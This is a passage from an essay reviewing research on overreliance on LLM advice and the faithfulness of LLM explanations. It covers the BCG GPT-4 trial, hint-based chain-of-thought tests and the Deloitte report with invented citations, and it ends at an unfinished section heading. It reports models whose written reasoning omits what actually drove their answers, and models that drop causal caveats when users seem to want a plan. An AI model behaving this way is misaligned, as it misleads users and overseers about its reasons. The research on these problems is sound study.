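An LLM's record on one task is a poor guide to the next, partly because it is hard to tell which tasks an LLM can do. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues call the boundary of AI's abilities jagged, because AI may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard. They ran a trial of GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a peer-reviewed journal in March 2026 (HBS AI Institute, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026).

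Consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster and produced better work on tasks that suited it, such as developing ideas for a new product. About half of the consultants in the study instead did a task that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4's ability. They had to advise a chief executive on which of a clothing company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed to favor one brand, but details in the interviews pointed to another. Consultants without AI were right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had both GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it.

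Graders nevertheless gave the GPT-4 users' written recommendations higher marks for quality. This is the trial's most direct evidence that polished recommendations can be wrong, and it suggests that a chief executive would have had trouble spotting the bad ones. But it does not show that polish misled the consultants. They may have trusted GPT-4 because it had done well for them before, or because its interpretation of the spreadsheet was the obvious one. To isolate the effect of polish, researchers would have to compare how people respond to rough and polished versions of the same wrong analysis.

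In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives the recent share prices of the chip maker Nvidia and asked them to forecast the price a month later. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, and the other half discussed the stock with each other. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious, and their forecasts became more accurate.

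Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons, including deference to ChatGPT as an authority and its tendency to project past trends forward. Research on LLM forecasts makes the second reason plausible. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that these forecasts overestimate how much recent trends in a share will continue, are too optimistic, and give ranges that are too narrow. An executive who adopted such a forecast would become both more optimistic and more certain.

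The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than 300 participants would suggest, because they all forecast the same share price over the same month. If Nvidia had risen sharply, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. The changes in optimism and confidence, however, do not depend on what the price did. They show that consulting ChatGPT and talking to colleagues can have opposite effects on both, but not whether the cause was ChatGPT's text, its advice or the absence of a colleague.

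In real businesses, the effect may depend on who receives the advice. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya (*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, 2023). Some could consult a GPT-4 adviser over WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. Over five months, the adviser made no difference to revenue and profit on average, but owners whose businesses were already doing well gained from it, and struggling owners did worse. The struggling owners may have been less able to tell good suggestions from bad ones, but they also tended to ask about harder problems, so the trial does not establish that they relied too much on the adviser.

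### What newer models change

Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced. BCG's consultants and the Kenyan owners used GPT-4, and Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o. The recruiters' AI predates ChatGPT. A current model would probably account for the clothing company's interview notes, so the drop from 84% to 60–70% is not a reliable estimate of how using AI affects consultants' accuracy today.

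Shaw and Nave's findings depend less on the age of the model, because they planted the errors themselves. A newer model under the same instructions would have given the same wrong answers, perhaps with a better rationale. But people using a newer model will usually encounter errors less often than in that experiment. Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters suggests that people will then check less, though total harm could still fall.

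Newer models can also produce unreliable analyses that contain no false statements. Suppose a company's data show that sales teams that use an LLM sell more than teams that do not. The LLM may have raised their sales, or the best teams may have adopted it first. A careful analyst would say that the data cannot show which explanation is right, and would suggest a trial before the company buys licences for everyone.

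Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested whether LLMs warn users when evidence is too weak to establish cause and effect. He wrote six scenarios about companies adopting AI, each with a correlation that didn't prove causation. He sent a total of 480 requests based on these scenarios to four models: OpenAI's GPT 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Half asked for an academic assessment of the evidence, and half asked for practical advice. An answer counted as cautious only if it included an acknowledgment that the evidence was insufficient, another possible explanation for the pattern, and a way to find the cause.

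Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of the academic answers were cautious, but only 6.7% to 18.3% of the practical ones were. Okumura asked for a concrete recommendation or a rationale for one in 200 of the practical requests, and only one answer was cautious. Managers are most likely to make this kind of request.

The models could produce the missing warnings. When Okumura asked them to reconsider their practical answers with cause and effect in mind, the share of cautious answers rose to between 71.4% and 100%. He suspects that training models to be helpful leads them to leave out warnings when the user seems to want a plan, but he did not test this. The evidence was too weak in all six scenarios, so he also did not test whether the reminder would produce needless warnings when the evidence was strong enough.

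A manager often has to act before anyone can prove cause and effect, so a recommendation without proof can still be a good one. But the LLM's answer looks the same whether the evidence is strong or weak. If the LLM tells the sales director that coffee-machine makers with local distributors sell more in Poland, every figure may be correct, but distributors may prefer brands that already sell well. She could check each number against its source and find nothing wrong, because the LLM's error was to leave out this other explanation.

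### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consultancy Deloitte, for which the department had agreed to pay about A$440,000. The review covered the rules and computer system the department uses to penalise jobseekers who miss obligations such as appointments. It had the usual findings, recommendations and long list of references.

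Christopher Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read a review that Deloitte had written for an Australian government department. He noticed that it cited a nonexistent book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He found other references to nonexistent works, and the review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. According to the Associated Press, the department said that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

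Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the invented sources, although a library search would have exposed the book in minutes. Readers normally take a reference as a sign that somebody has already looked at the source, which may be why so few look again. Rudge knew Crawford's work independently of the report, so he became suspicious without looking the book up. The director's Danish office lacks that kind of independent knowledge.

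It is less clear whether the department overrelied in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that the recommendations were wrong. Deloitte accepted false evidence for conclusions that may have been right. It may have had enough other evidence to support them, or it may have reached them without using the invented sources. If it did not use those sources, the department could not learn from them why Deloitte gave that advice.

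## Whether a written explanation reports the model's reasons and its uncertainty

A client who doubts a consultant's advice can ask how he reached it. A manager who uses an LLM gets the reasons without asking, in the written explanation. If they are the real reasons, she should be able to find the weak one and override the recommendation. This is the usual argument that written explanations improve decisions, and it has five premises:

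1. The text reports what produced the recommendation.
2. It conveys how sure the model should be.
3. It contains something that separates right recommendations from wrong ones.
4. The reader can check that, and will.
5. The reader responds to the quality of the reasons and not to their style.

If all five are true, people will make better decisions with the AI because they will accept more of its right recommendations and fewer of its wrong ones. In the Polish case, the explanation would have to mention the market figure behind the recommendation, use a tone that conveys doubt about it, and give enough detail to show that the figure covers all small kitchen appliances. The director would then have to look at the figure and give it more weight than how well the page reads.

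Regulators, firms and developers all rely on versions of this argument. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) points out that the European Union's AI Act mandates human oversight of AI systems. Oversight achieves little unless the human can tell when the system is wrong. Financial firms use explainable AI in credit scoring and fraud detection to support auditing, compliance and users' trust. Vendors also have an interest in the argument, since a cautious buyer will more readily approve a system that gives reasons.

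Many developers treat an LLM's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering, as an explanation. According to *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), they have already applied it in medicine, law and finance. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% made central claims that hold only if this text reflects what the model computed. These included 14 of the 35 medical papers and 3 of the 13 papers in law and finance. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so these figures are rough.

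### How an LLM writes an explanation

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. When the director asks why the firm should enter Poland, the LLM runs the same kind of calculation on a text that now includes its own recommendation, and produces a likely continuation. People who recommend entering a market usually mention demand, rivals and margins, so the LLM's explanation probably will too. Nothing in the process guarantees that these considerations produced the recommendation.

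A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer, and in mathematics it often makes the answer better. But the calculation behind each token can use information that never appears in the text. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal calculations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on sums such as 36 + 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, its explanation gave the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the lookup table.

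An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what produced the recommendation. Barez and colleagues require that each stated step made a difference, that the answer depended on the stated reasoning and not on something else, and that the text omits nothing important. They do not require a full record of the calculation. They add that the reasoning should be sound, though they concede that a model can reason incorrectly. Soundness is the wrong requirement for catching errors, because an accurate report of a bad argument, including the kitchen appliances, would help the director much more than a good argument composed afterwards.

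### Tests with planted hints

Researchers usually cannot see what caused a model's answer, but they can introduce a cause themselves and check whether the explanation mentions it. They ask a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer, and pick out the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint evidently changed the answer in those cases, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

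In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, they rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers. A firm could create such a pattern by accident if it showed an LLM five old proposals as examples of the format and the board had approved all five.

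Newer models that reason at length before they answer still often leave out what influenced the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two such models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), including flagships released between October 2025 and March 2026. He used 498 exam questions and six kinds of hints, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more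 often.

These figures look much better than Anthropic's, but the two studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's test. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since 2025, and that he counted acknowledgments more generously. The scores depend heavily on the counting method. An LLM judge that considered whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion classed 53.9% of those cases as faithful, while a method that began by searching for phrases about what the professor believed classed 97.3% as faithful. Apparently the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often did not present the opinion as a reason for their answer.

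A manager is more likely to read the final answer than the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two texts in 10,506 cases from the same experiment. Words connected with the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither text in 11.8%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%. The models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, followed the hint 819 times and never mentioned it in a final answer, though it did so in 93% of its chains of thought.

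The gap between the two texts probably overstates how much a business user would miss. Young's prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, so some final answers may have been too short to explain anything. His list of words included "consistent" and "source", which can appear by chance in a long chain of thought. He also did not test the closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude.

When the hint was the professor's opinion, it appeared in both texts in 58.8% of cases. When the hint was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, it appeared only in the chain of thought in 72.2% of cases. Similarly, if the director asks for a third revision of the Polish plan, the LLM may recommend Poland again partly because it did so before, while its explanation mentions only demand and margins.

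### When an unfaithful explanation is good enough

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because any readable explanation has to leave something out. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests with hints can overstate unfaithfulness, but reply that any notable degree of it is still dangerous. Both points apply to the director. If demand and margins did count in favour of Poland, but her evident enthusiasm decided the outcome, then most of the explanation is true, but it omits the factor she most needed to know about.

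One can also defend explanations without claiming that they are faithful. Suppose an LLM advises the director not to sign with a Polish distributor because clause 14 of the contract lets the distributor leave at a week's notice. She can read the clause, and if the LLM has described it correctly, she has a good reason not to sign, whatever produced the advice. Mathematicians likewise accept a proof because its steps are valid, regardless of how its author thought of it.

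This defence works when the text contains everything the conclusion needs and the reader can confirm each part. It works less well when a recommendation depends on weighing many considerations. An LLM that recommends Poland for a bad reason can still list five true facts in Poland's favour, and the director could confirm all five without learning any of the facts against it. A faithful explanation would at least show her the bad reason.

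A firm that wants to know how the system will treat other cases needs explanations that report the system's actual reasons. Suppose a bank uses an LLM to screen loan applications, and the explanations cite low income when the applicant's postcode made the difference. Each explanation may be a reasonable argument for that rejection, but the bank will wrongly expect a higher income to change the result, and an auditor who looks for discrimination in the explanations will not find it. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who relied on that reasoning would look for the wrong fault.

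Barez and colleagues regard an unfaithful explanation that omits a shortcut, like the lookup table, as still useful once somebody has validated it. They call an explanation actively misleading if it invents reasons for an answer that a hint produced. The director could test for that by asking about Poland again in a new conversation, without revealing what she hopes to hear.

### How sure the model should be

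An explanation that omits the model's real reasons could still help if it showed how far to trust the recommendation. LLMs contain some information about this. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probability that the model assigns to each option. These probabilities correspond reasonably well to how often the answers are right, but ordinary users see only the model's text.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how well written explanations convey a model's uncertainty to readers. They recorded the probabilities that GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o assigned to their own answers, and had each model explain those answers. A total of 301 people read the questions and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

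Readers can misjudge an LLM's accuracy in two ways. If it gets six questions out of ten right, a reader who puts the chance of a correct answer at 85% every time is too confident by 25 percentage points. Another who puts it at 60% every time is correct on average but cannot tell which four answers are wrong. Steyvers and colleagues measured a calibration gap, between people's confidence in the answers and the model's confidence, and a discrimination gap, between how well each of these separates right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination gap is probably more serious for a manager, because she has to choose which recommendations to override.

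People who read the models' ordinary explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. This is a particular danger in business, where a director who is unsure about a one-page explanation may well ask for a fuller report. An LLM can write ten pages without adding any evidence, and she may feel surer after reading them.

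The researchers also matched the wording of the explanations to the model's probabilities. An explanation opened with an expression of doubt when the probability was low and with an expression of confidence when it was high. Both gaps narrowed. Ordinary explanations therefore leave out information about uncertainty that the model has and that a few words could convey.

Some of the overconfidence may have been reasonable. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Participants, most of whom did not know the subjects, may have assumed that a chatbot usually does better than that. But that assumption cannot explain why longer texts made them more confident.

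Wording the explanation to match the model's confidence would not have saved the Polish plan, because an LLM that misreads a market figure may be just as confident as one that reads it correctly. The model's own probability is a good guide to how sure it should be only if somebody has compared it with results on similar questions. That comparison is possible for exam questions, which have an answer key, but few firms have entered enough foreign markets to make it.

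It is also uncertain how much careful wording changes what people do. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) had 136 people identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI that was right about six of them. The written explanations used confident words such as "definitely", tentative words such as "might be", or neither. The tone had no significant effect on whether people followed the AI appropriately, though 31 participants said they would like it to reflect the AI's confidence. This study recorded whether people changed their own answers, whereas Steyvers and colleagues asked how likely an answer was to be right. Only 69 of the 136 participants saw written explanations, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

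### Made-up and wrong explanations

Unfaithful explanations would do less harm if readers could recognise them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) tested how people react to "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but have no connection to how the system works. Their 80 participants judged whether ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last. They then saw predictions from a fictitious AI that had supposedly learned from artists, countries and lyrics. The researchers set these predictions to be right half of the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations written by ChatGPT as though a randomly chosen line from each song had decided the prediction.

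The bogus explanations did not make people follow the AI more. Participants in both groups switched to the AI's answer only about 8% of the time when it disagreed with them. They had good reason to ignore it, since they were right about two-thirds of the time on their own. But with so few switches, the experiment could hardly have detected an effect in either direction.

The participants' comments are more informative. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery or the tempo, though the AI had only the lyrics and a few facts about the song, which covered neither. No participant pointed this out. Of the 23 people who commented on how plausible the explanations were, two called them implausible and one noticed that they contradicted each other. Spillner and colleagues had not warned participants to look for such problems, but office chatbots don't normally warn their users either.

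Spitzer and colleagues studied a different failure, in which the advice is right but the explanation is wrong. They had 160 people classify 12 photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, and then six more without help. GPT-4o's advice was always right, but for one group the explanation described features that did not belong to the style it named.

| | Right answers on the first 12 buildings | Right answers afterwards, without AI |
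|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| **Advice only** | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| **Advice with a correct explanation** | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| **Advice with a wrong explanation** | 86.0% | 63.3% |

On the first 12 buildings, people with wrong explanations did significantly worse than people with correct ones, but not significantly worse than people with no explanation. Most of those given wrong explanations still took the advice, which was correct. It is hard to say that they should have done otherwise, because although an explanation that did not fit was a good reason to doubt the advice, overriding it would have led to a wrong answer. Overriding correct advice is underreliance, though Spitzer and colleagues interpret these harmful overrides as a sign of overreliance. Because all the advice was correct, their experiment cannot show whether flawed explanations help people catch wrong advice.

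Wrong explanations may also do harm later. When the AI was gone, people who had read wrong explanations did worse than people who had read correct ones, though the evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.085). Those who had read wrong explanations also described the three styles less accurately than people who had received only the advice, as graded by an LLM. Similarly, if the director enters a profitable market on correct advice with a wrong explanation, she may use the same reasoning to choose her next market.

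In Morrison and colleagues' bird experiment, the AI sometimes named the wrong species after an expert had identified the bird correctly. In those cases, it made no significant difference whether the written explanation fitted the species the AI had named. The fit did matter for other participants, who saw three photographs of supposedly similar birds instead of a text. These experts kept their right answer 57% of the time when the photographs clashed with the AI's wrong advice, but only 29% of the time when they matched it. The clash seems to have warned them. An LLM that has misread a market report will seldom give such a warning, because it writes the explanation to fit the recommendation.

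## Whether the reader can check the explanation, and at what cost

To find a mistake in an LLM's explanation, the director usually has to compare it with something else, such as the market reports, the contract or her own knowledge of the trade. So the explanation has to contain something that distinguishes right recommendations from wrong ones, and she has to be able and willing to check it.

### What an explanation can add

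Suppose the director already has everything the LLM used: the accounts, the price list and the market reports. An explanation drawn from the same documents cannot give her any new facts. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove this for an ideal reader, who draws every correct inference from whatever she has. Let R be the best average result that such a reader can reach with given information. Then

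R(data, recommendation, explanation) = R(data, recommendation),

because the system computed the explanation from the data and the recommendation. For an ideal reader with all the data, even the recommendation adds nothing.

Real readers are not ideal, so an explanation can still help them use information they already have. If it tells a director to look at clause 14 of a 90-page distribution contract, she can find the clause in a minute, even though it was in her files all along. An LLM may also bring in facts from its training or the web that were not in her files. The theorem does not cover those facts, but she has to find out whether they are true.

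No explanation can make decisions more accurate than those an ideal reader would make from the same data. Suppose that 70% of a firm's market entries succeed, so a manager who always enters is right 70% of the time, and that an ideal reader of the firm's data would be right 74% of the time. Even a very clear explanation of those data can then improve on always entering by at most four percentage points, and the possible gain is smaller for managers who already use most of the information in the data.

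Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied this reasoning to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, people were poor at spotting fake ones by themselves, and highlighting the words behind the AI's prediction raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to the information people's own judgements already reflected, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points.

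However, highlighting words at random also raised accuracy in the hotel study, by 7 points (3 to 10), even though random highlights cannot help anyone understand a review. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cautions that in this and similar studies the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more would have improved their results. This may explain the gain from random highlights. With a less accurate AI, the same highlights might have lowered participants' accuracy.

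An explanation might help more if it focused on information the reader lacks. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, then revise each guess after seeing an AI's estimate. One AI used six facts about each house, two of which the researchers had disguised as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" so that participants could learn little from them. Seeing this AI's estimate alone cut people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding a table of how much each fact had moved the estimate made no real difference, with error falling by 5.88 points. When the researchers also highlighted the facts that gave the AI an advantage over people, error fell by 6.94 points.

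The gain is only about one point, in an experiment designed to give people too little information. To choose the highlights, the researchers also needed people's unaided guesses, which they had recorded beforehand. A firm could do the same for monthly sales forecasts if its managers wrote down their own forecasts first, but not for a decision it makes only once, such as entering Poland.

### Answers that a reader can verify

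Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Verifiability here means how far an explanation lets the reader confirm that the recommendation is right with less work than solving the problem from scratch.

A path through a maze is the clearest example of an explanation that is easy to check. Finding the way through a large maze is slow, but anyone can trace a drawn path with a finger. If it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. A figure cited from a contract is almost as easy to check, because a director can look it up, though she may miss an appendix that changes it. But if an LLM predicts sales of 8,000 machines in the fifth year, no written explanation can prove the forecast right, because sales will depend on rivals, exchange rates and fashions that nobody can know yet.

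The director could still have caught the Polish mistake about kitchen appliances, because it was in a part of the forecast that concerned the present or the past. Such parts include the size of the market, rivals' prices and the arithmetic. She can correct errors in them without showing that the forecast will come true.

Checking an explanation can often confirm a recommendation but not rule it out. If a suggested path through a maze crosses a wall, another path may still lead to the same exit, just as a bad argument for Poland does not make Poland a bad market. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which one is nearest. A valid path to one exit is then little help, because the reader cannot see how far away the others are. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would help, but they did not test this. Many business choices are also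 comparisons. A sound case for Poland does not show that Poland is better than Czechia, so the director would need the same analysis of both.

Even an AI that is usually wrong can help people if they can verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that gets only 10% right, but whose explanations always let her tell whether its answer is right. She accepts the AI's answer in those 10% of cases and classifies the rest herself, so she gets 10% + 0.9 × 80% = 82% right.

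Fok and Weld support their thesis with 29 results from earlier studies. They judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, and in all five, people with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including experiments on share prices, lending, apartment prices and fraud, people with AI did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were public, and the five successes used tasks such as mazes and trivia questions, which may suit explanations for other reasons.

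Guo, Ustun and Hullman object that an explanation can help even if it doesn't let people verify the AI's recommendation, for instance by showing that the AI is unreliable and that they should use their own information. In the earlier example of a hundred decisions, the age of the LLM's data was such a clue, because old data made an error more likely without proving the recommendation wrong. Fok and Weld's claim that explanations help only when they allow verification therefore seems too strong. But a clue like this is useful only if the reader has some better judgement to fall back on.

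*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well LLM-written justifications let a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because raters accepted more of their wrong answers. Training a model on preferred answers also seemed to hide errors. In one test, a small model solved school arithmetic problems, and raters were shown its justifications for wrong answers they had missed without them. They caught 71.7% of these errors before the training and 60.2% after it. The justifications may not be the only cause, since a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

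In tests with LLMs as raters, rewriting the justifications in another style did not help, and neither did matching their tone to the model's confidence. Raters did better when the researchers added information from outside the original answer, by comparing a mathematical solution with the model's other attempts or by checking a factual answer against an external source. In a small trial with 19 students, people judged 83.6% of mathematical answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is no evidence that justifications helped or harmed.

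### When a check is worth its cost

Checking a recommendation sometimes takes more time, effort and money than it saves. Let c be the total that one check takes, p the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, and L the loss that the firm avoids by finding it.

If the director follows the recommendation without checking, the firm's expected loss is p × L. If she checks, she pays c every time, and an error still gets past her with probability 1 − d, so the expected loss is p × (1 − d) × L + c. Checking is the cheaper policy when

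p × d × L > c.

Suppose the recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check finds half of all errors, a mistake would lose the firm €100,000, and the check takes €400 of the director's time. The check is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × €100,000 = €5,000, far more than its €400 cost. The table changes one of these four numbers at a time, keeping the others as above.

| | Starting value | The check no longer pays if the value is |
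|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the advice is wrong (p)** | 10% | below 0.8% |
| **Chance that a check finds the error (d)** | 50% | below 4% |
| **Loss avoided (L)** | €100,000 | below €8,000 |
| **Cost of checking (c)** | €400 | above €5,000 |

With €100,000 at stake, the director should check even an LLM that is right 99 times out of 100. If the LLM recommends an office chair supplier and a mistake would cost €5,000, the same check is worth only €250, so she should accept the recommendation without checking it.

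A good explanation lowers the cost of a check (c) or raises the chance that the check finds an error (d). If a page reference cuts the cost from €400 to €20, checking is worthwhile for any loss above €400. If the explanation lists the products that the market figure covers, the director is more likely to notice the kitchen appliances, and raising d to 90% makes the check worth €9,000. A warning should raise her estimate of the chance of an error (p), which helps if she had underestimated it. An incentive changes the share of the loss (L) that she bears. If she bears only 5%, the check is worth €250 to her, and she has no private reason to put €400 of effort into it.

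The rule assumes that a check never makes her reject good advice. Suppose checking leads her to reject 5% of sound recommendations, and each mistake costs the firm €100,000 in missed profit. Since 90% of recommendations are sound, these false alarms cost 0.9 × 0.05 × €100,000 = €4,500 on average. That reduces the benefit of checking from €5,000 to €500, against a cost of €400. If she rejected 6%, checking would do more harm than good even if it were free. False alarms are rare when someone traces a path through a maze, but likely when someone looks for weak points in a market forecast, because every forecast has some.

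A second check is worth less than the first because, if the first finds nothing, the chance of an error falls from 10% to about 5.3%. Another equally good check is then worth about €2,600. By the same calculation, the fifth is worth €345, and the director should stop after four. But this assumes each check has a fresh chance of finding what the others missed, which is untrue if she reads the same page four times.

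### Experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh costs against benefits roughly as the rule prescribes. Their five experiments, with 731 people recruited online, are the main evidence against the view that explanations cannot reduce overreliance.

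Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to pick the right one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in a pilot (83.5%). The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path, either drawn on the maze or written beside it as directions such as "left, left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall.

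The table gives the main results on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not in percentage points. A larger figure means a larger fall in overreliance, and an interval that includes zero means there may have been no fall.

| Change | Mazes | Fall in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| **Drawn path instead of no path** | Easy | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| | Medium | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
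| | Hard | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| **Drawn path instead of written directions** | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| | Hard | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| **Bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01 per right answer** | Hard | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The drawn path clearly helped only in the hard mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort that checking takes. In a small maze, people can find the exit almost as quickly as they can follow the path, so it saves them little, whereas in a large maze it saves them a long search. The path also raised the share of right answers in the hard mazes, so people were not just rejecting more advice. The result for medium mazes is unclear because the interval includes both no benefit and a sizeable one.

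Of the explanations in these experiments, the written directions are the most like an LLM's. They described the same path as the drawing, so a reader could have found the same errors, but only by matching each word to a square. People who got the written directions followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who got no explanation.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes at both rates of pay and followed fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents. In the fifth, people could give up part of their pay to see the AI's path. Out of 100 credits, worth ten cents, they gave up about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions. The sums are tiny, but the result suggests that people value an explanation more when it saves them effort.

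Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make errors impossible to miss by turning the line blue from the point where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. In an office, software might mark every figure in a report that differs from its source. Such software would not have caught the Polish mistake if the LLM had copied the figure for kitchen appliances correctly.

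### How far business analysis resembles a maze

Some business tasks resemble a large maze. A delivery schedule that respects every driver's working hours can take days to devise but only a few minutes to check. When an LLM searches for every contract that expires before June, the director can also check the results quickly by opening each contract it lists, but she cannot tell from the list which ones are missing.

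Market analysis is harder to check than a maze. The participants could see every wall, and every error showed up in the path, so a careful check would always find it. The director cannot see the whole Polish market, and the LLM's mistake may lie in something it left out. In that case, no explanation can make d high, even if it makes checking easy. The participants had also practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether they were right.

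Before the maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues tried a task closer to office reading, in which people answered questions about one or five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Some of them saw the AI's answer highlighted in the text. Neither of the two studies seemed to show a large effect, and the researchers stopped them early without reporting figures. They suspect the task was too easy because people could skim the paragraphs for key words, as several participants wrote that they had. This explanation is reasonable, but a director can also skim a five-page report, so the result may still be relevant to business decisions.

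Putting the evidence next to the answer can make written work easier to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and let them open the two documents behind each verdict with a click. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Participants found the documents more useful than anything else on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, and turned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. That is a sensible way to save time if bad explanations are easy to spot, but they can read well, as the page about Poland did.

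People do not always look at the evidence even when they have it. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people given LLM answers with links to sources opened any of them only 22–28% of the time. They still overrelied less than people without links. Warren and colleagues suggest that the sources' reputations may have had more effect than their contents. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative. A reference makes checking easier for readers who look it up, but it can also reassure those who do not, as Deloitte's invented sources may have done.

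## What happened to decisions when explanations were added

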